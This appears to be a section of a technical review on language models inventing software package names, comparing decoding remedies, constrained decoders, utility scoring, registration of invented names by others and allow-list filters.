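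### Comparing two predictions

To correct a wrong token that the model ranks first, a decoder has to change the order. Contrastive decoding does this by comparing the model with a weaker one and favouring tokens that the stronger model rates much more highly. A related method, DoLa, needs only one model. Text passes through a model's layers in sequence, and software can read off a provisional prediction after an early layer as well as the final one. DoLa scores each token by how much its probability has grown:

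score = log(final probability / early probability)

Suppose `auto` has a probability of 0.5 in both the early and final layers, while `sdk` rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The ratios are 1 and 4, so DoLa picks `sdk`, although greedy decoding would pick `auto`. DoLa excludes tokens whose final probability is far below that of the most likely token, to avoid absurd choices. The idea is that later layers add factual information to early predictions of what sounds natural. But if an early layer already favours the right token, the ratio penalises it.

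Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, used this comparison only where it seemed likely to help. They had GPT-4o mark the false parts of model answers, then used reinforcement learning to train a small network that decides at each token whether to contrast layers or decode greedily.

On package requests, this lowered the average rate for nine models from 15.9 to 12.6 percent in Python and from 12.3 to 8.4 percent in JavaScript, compared with greedy decoding. The detailed figures show drops of up to 6.7 percentage points in Python and 9.7 in JavaScript, though an appendix gives the largest Python reduction as 6.5 percent. GLM-4's JavaScript rate rose from 9.6 to 13.1 percent.

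Djire and colleagues tested a version of the same method and concluded that it generally did worse than ordinary sampling. Averaging their detailed results over the four languages shows that two models are responsible:

| Average share of packages that are invented | All eight models | Without the two DeepSeek-Coder models |
|---|---|---|
| Default sampling | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| Greedy | 25.6% | 21.7% |
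| Contrastive decoding | 29.8% | 23.7% |
| DoLa | 38.0% | 23.1% |
| Active layer contrast | 33.8% | 25.2% |
| Nudging | 26.5% | 17.1% |

Active layer contrast beat default sampling in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language and lost in 11, including all eight with DeepSeek-Coder. It beat greedy decoding, the baseline that Zhang and colleagues used, in only eight of the 32.

The two studies share two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, and there the disagreement mostly disappears. In Python, Llama's rate fell from 23.0 to 16.2 percent in the first study and from 24.5 to 21.9 percent in the second, relative to greedy decoding. Mistral's fell from 19.0 to 13.4 percent and from 14.6 to 9.9 percent. Most of the conflict therefore comes from other models and from differences in the method:

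- **Trigger:** Djire and colleagues replaced the trained network with a fixed rule that contrasts layers whenever the model is uncertain enough. Zhang and colleagues had found that fixed rules did worse than their network on general questions, but those rules acted when the model was confident, so the finding doesn't settle how good the opposite rule is.
- **Layers:** The later study used the same four early layers for every model. The earlier one chose between lower and higher layers for each model, having found that the better choice varies.
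- **Repetition:** The later study also penalised tokens that the model had already used. This might do harm in a list of packages whose names share parts, although nobody tested it separately.

The two studies also used different prompts and scoring. The earlier one used the 2024 benchmark and searched the registries for each name, while the later one used new requests and also accepted standard-library modules. Layer contrast seems able to help some models by a few points, but users should test it on each model because it can also fail badly. With the active version, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's hallucination rate in Python rose from 12.6 to 41.4 percent.

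Nudging has the lowest average in the last column. When the probability of the model's top token falls below 0.4, a second model supplies the next token. In these tests, the second model was the largest in the same family, so a small model may have improved partly because the larger one wrote the difficult tokens. Nudging also damaged code, and with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, 29 percent of the Rust programs had syntax errors.

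None of these decoders helped reliably when the request contained a false name. Active layer contrast beat default sampling in only six of 32 combinations, and DoLa raised Gemma 4B's Rust rate from 49.7 to 87.1 percent. The false name makes its own tokens more probable, and a decoder that uses only the model has no outside information to correct for this.

### Useful packages

A decoder can lower both the per-prompt average and the mention-level rate by making the model recommend fewer packages. For example, nudging lowered the pooled Python rate from 24.7 to 21.3 percent, but the number of real packages recommended fell from about 60,000 to about 14,000.

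Djire and colleagues therefore introduced a package utility score. For each request they built a reference set R from the package behind the request and the packages with the most similar descriptions. If G is the set of packages the model names:

precision = |G ∩ R| / |G|

recall = |G ∩ R| / |R|

utility = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model names four packages, two of which are in a reference set of five. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.4, and its utility is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. An empty answer has a utility of 0.

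Greedy decoding had the highest utility on all five reference sets the team tried. With the contrastive methods, the DeepSeek-Coder models made almost no useful recommendations, which confirms that their high rates of inventing packages were part of a broader failure.

The utility scores are only a rough guide to usefulness. When the reference set contained only the original package, average utility was 15.5 out of 100, but a model got no credit for naming an equally good alternative. With ten packages in the set, the average fell to 4.3, partly because a model that names three packages can match at most three of the ten. A reference set taken from the models' own code gave the highest average, 21.0, but it gives a model credit for repeating its own choices. Any test of a remedy should still include a measure like this, because a model that named no packages would look ideal if judged only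 by its rate of invented names.

### Allowing only listed names

A stricter decoder prevents the model from writing a name that isn't on the list. At each step, it gives zero probability to every token that can't lead to a listed name. It allows a space or line break only when the name so far is complete.

Suppose the list has three names, `@opentelemetry/api`, `@opentelemetry/sdk-node` and `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. After the scope and slash, the model may write `api`, `sdk` or `auto`, since each begins a listed name. If it writes `auto`, the next character must be a hyphen, because no listed name ends there.

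With the same probabilities as before, including 0.6 for a hyphen after `auto` and 0.4 for stopping there, a task that needs `sdk-node` has these outcomes if every other step is certain:

| Name | Unconstrained | Only listed names | Reject inventions and try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| `@opentelemetry/sdk-node` (right) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node` (real but wrong) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
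| `@opentelemetry/api` (real but wrong) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| `@opentelemetry/auto` (invented) | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The constraint prevents the invented name, but all of that name's probability goes to a wrong package because the model has already generated `auto`. Discarding the whole name and sampling again would work better here, but it loses that advantage when the model invents the same name every time, as models often do.

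*PackMonitor* applies the constraint to Python. When its parser detects `pip install` in a code block, it limits the model to 706,618 names from PyPI until the line ends. It stores these names as a finite automaton, which maps each partial name to the characters that may follow it. Because a token can contain several characters, the software checks the whole token against this map before allowing it.

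The researchers tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, giving each 1,000 requests that another model had written to provoke invented packages. Without the constraint, between 3.3 and 8.4 percent of the packages were invented, and with it none were. The constraint rules out invented packages by design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. It doesn't show whether the models chose suitable packages.

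The constraint added only 0.06 to 0.58 seconds to response times, an increase of 7 to 28 percent. The paper's summary gives a maximum increase of 0.3 seconds, but CodeLlama's response time rose from 2.43 to 3.01 seconds. Its responses also included about 50 percent more packages with the constraint, which may account for some of the extra time. Building the automaton takes 4.4 seconds for a list of 700,000 names, so the software builds it once in advance and then loads it in less than a tenth of a second.

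HumanEval scores were identical for all five models. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because the problems require short functions and give a model little reason to write an install command.

The guarantee of zero invented packages applies only to install commands, not to `import` lines, requirements files, Dockerfiles (which describe how to set up a program's environment) or the work of coding agents. Most responses in the 2024 study had no install command. A response that reaches its length limit halfway through a name could also end with an invalid one. The grammar in *PackMonitor* allows only package names between `pip install` and the end of the line, but a practical tool would also need to allow version numbers and options.

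The list excludes packages published since the last update and a company's private packages, unless somebody adds them. It also includes anything an attacker has already published, which is the same weakness that allows oracle poisoning in retraining. The method also needs control over the probabilities of individual tokens. The companies that run closed models have this control, but their customers usually don't.

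Checking names after the model has finished is simpler than constraining the decoder, and it works with any model. With a good table of import names, the check can also cover import lines. It can warn the user about a missing name, whereas the constrained decoder writes something else without a warning, which hides the evidence that the model was unreliable at that point. A decoder could keep that evidence by recording how much probability it removed. In the OpenTelemetry example, it removed 40 percent at the end of `auto`, which would be a good reason to ask the user to check the name.

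### Real packages that do the wrong job

A model asked to extract tables from PDF files may recommend `pip install tabula`. The command works, but Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, found that it installs a tool for formatting plain-text tables, last updated in November 2012. The PDF tool is `tabula-py`. Similarly, `haystack` on PyPI searches a program's memory for data structures, while the popular framework for building applications with language models is `haystack-ai`.

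The wrong package can also stop the right one from working. Both `tabula` and `tabula-py` use the import name `tabula`, and tabula-py's *FAQ* tells users who can't load `read_pdf` to remove `tabula` before they install `tabula-py`. Neither an existence check nor a constrained decoder would prevent this, because `tabula` is in the registry.

Registries contain so many names that a lookup will accept words nobody meant as packages. Schipper collected the install commands that his own coding agents had proposed in August 2026. An early version of his script picked up the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries" from the agents' sentences, and all three were registered. The 121 genuine commands contained 34 different packages. Only one, an unpublished tool of his own, was missing from the registries, so the lookup's only warning was a false alarm. One developer's records can't establish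 a rate.

### How often somebody registers an invented name

An existence check cannot catch an invented name once somebody registers it. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's five models invented in April 2026, 25 (1.1 percent) had been registered by 7 November. Among the registered names that he had never published, the median time to registration was 89 days.

Most of these registrations may be harmless. Churilov did not inspect the files in 22 of the packages. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a reservation. The remaining package had contained malware, and npm had replaced it with a placeholder. Researchers and defenders also register such names, so the total is not a count of attacks.

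He could also examine whether publishing such names attracts attackers, because the list of names that all five models invent was accidentally added to his public code repository on 30 April and stayed there for six months. His main comparison was with unpublished names that exactly four models invent, with the groups matched by frequency and length of name. None of the 87 published names in this comparison had been registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished ones, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5).

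The study is too small to show that publishing the list is safe. If 1 percent of names would normally be registered, publication would have to raise that to about 10.5 percent for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. The interval still allows an increase of 2.5 points, which would more than double a normal rate of 1 or 2 percent. Attackers could also have missed the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads.

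Twenty-three of the suggested names were known to have hosted malware. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the malicious packages with placeholders before the tests, so a lookup would find the placeholders and approve the names. The other ten were PyPI packages that no longer existed, so a lookup would reject them unless somebody published under the same names again.

Registries can also block names from being registered. When Churilov sent PyPI his earlier list of more than 100 invented Python names, its security team replied that existing rules left only 41 available to register. Blocking more of the commonly invented names would protect users of every model, including people who never check what they install.

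### Allow-lists by age and popularity

A stricter filter might accept only packages that have existed for some time or that many people use. Spracklen and colleagues consider a list of known-good packages more effective than checking only that a package exists, but call it a blunt tool that needs constant updating.

An age limit gives registries and security companies time to find malware, but an attacker can wait until a package is old enough to pass. Churilov's study found 24 previously unpublished names that somebody had since registered. At least half had been registered for more than 100 days when he checked, so a minimum age of 90 days would have let those through. A filter could instead accept only packages older than the model, much like BOUND's cutoff rule in training, but it would block useful new packages and still accept `tabula`.

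Popularity is harder to fake, but an invented name can become popular when models suggest it and users install it, as happened with the test package `huggingface-cli`. Allowing only popular packages also excludes most of the registry. The 20,000 most downloaded packages make up little more than 2 percent of PyPI, and although many of the others are abandoned, some are the only tool for a specialised job.

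Nobody appears to have measured how many legitimate recommendations such a filter would block, but even a small share could outnumber the registered inventions. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 packages and invents 40 of them, and somebody has registered 1 percent of the invented names. On average, 0.4 of the recommendations would then be inventions that install. A filter that blocked 2 percent of the 960 real packages would stop about 19 of them, or nearly 50 for every registered invention. Users who see that many false alarms may ignore them or turn the filter off.

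The filter would mostly inconvenience people who need rare packages. A model is also most likely to get a name wrong when the package is rare, so dropping the filter for these requests would remove it where it is most useful. A tool could install popular packages automatically and ask a person to approve the rest, showing the package's description next to the task. For `tabula`, the words "ASCII table" beside a request about PDF files might reveal the mistake.

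Software could do part of this comparison by reading a package's files without installing it and checking that they contain the functions the model's code calls. A program that uses `read_pdf` would fail the check with `tabula` and pass with `tabula-py`. The check would catch accidental mix-ups more reliably than malicious packages, because an attacker who knew which functions model-written code tends to call could include them.
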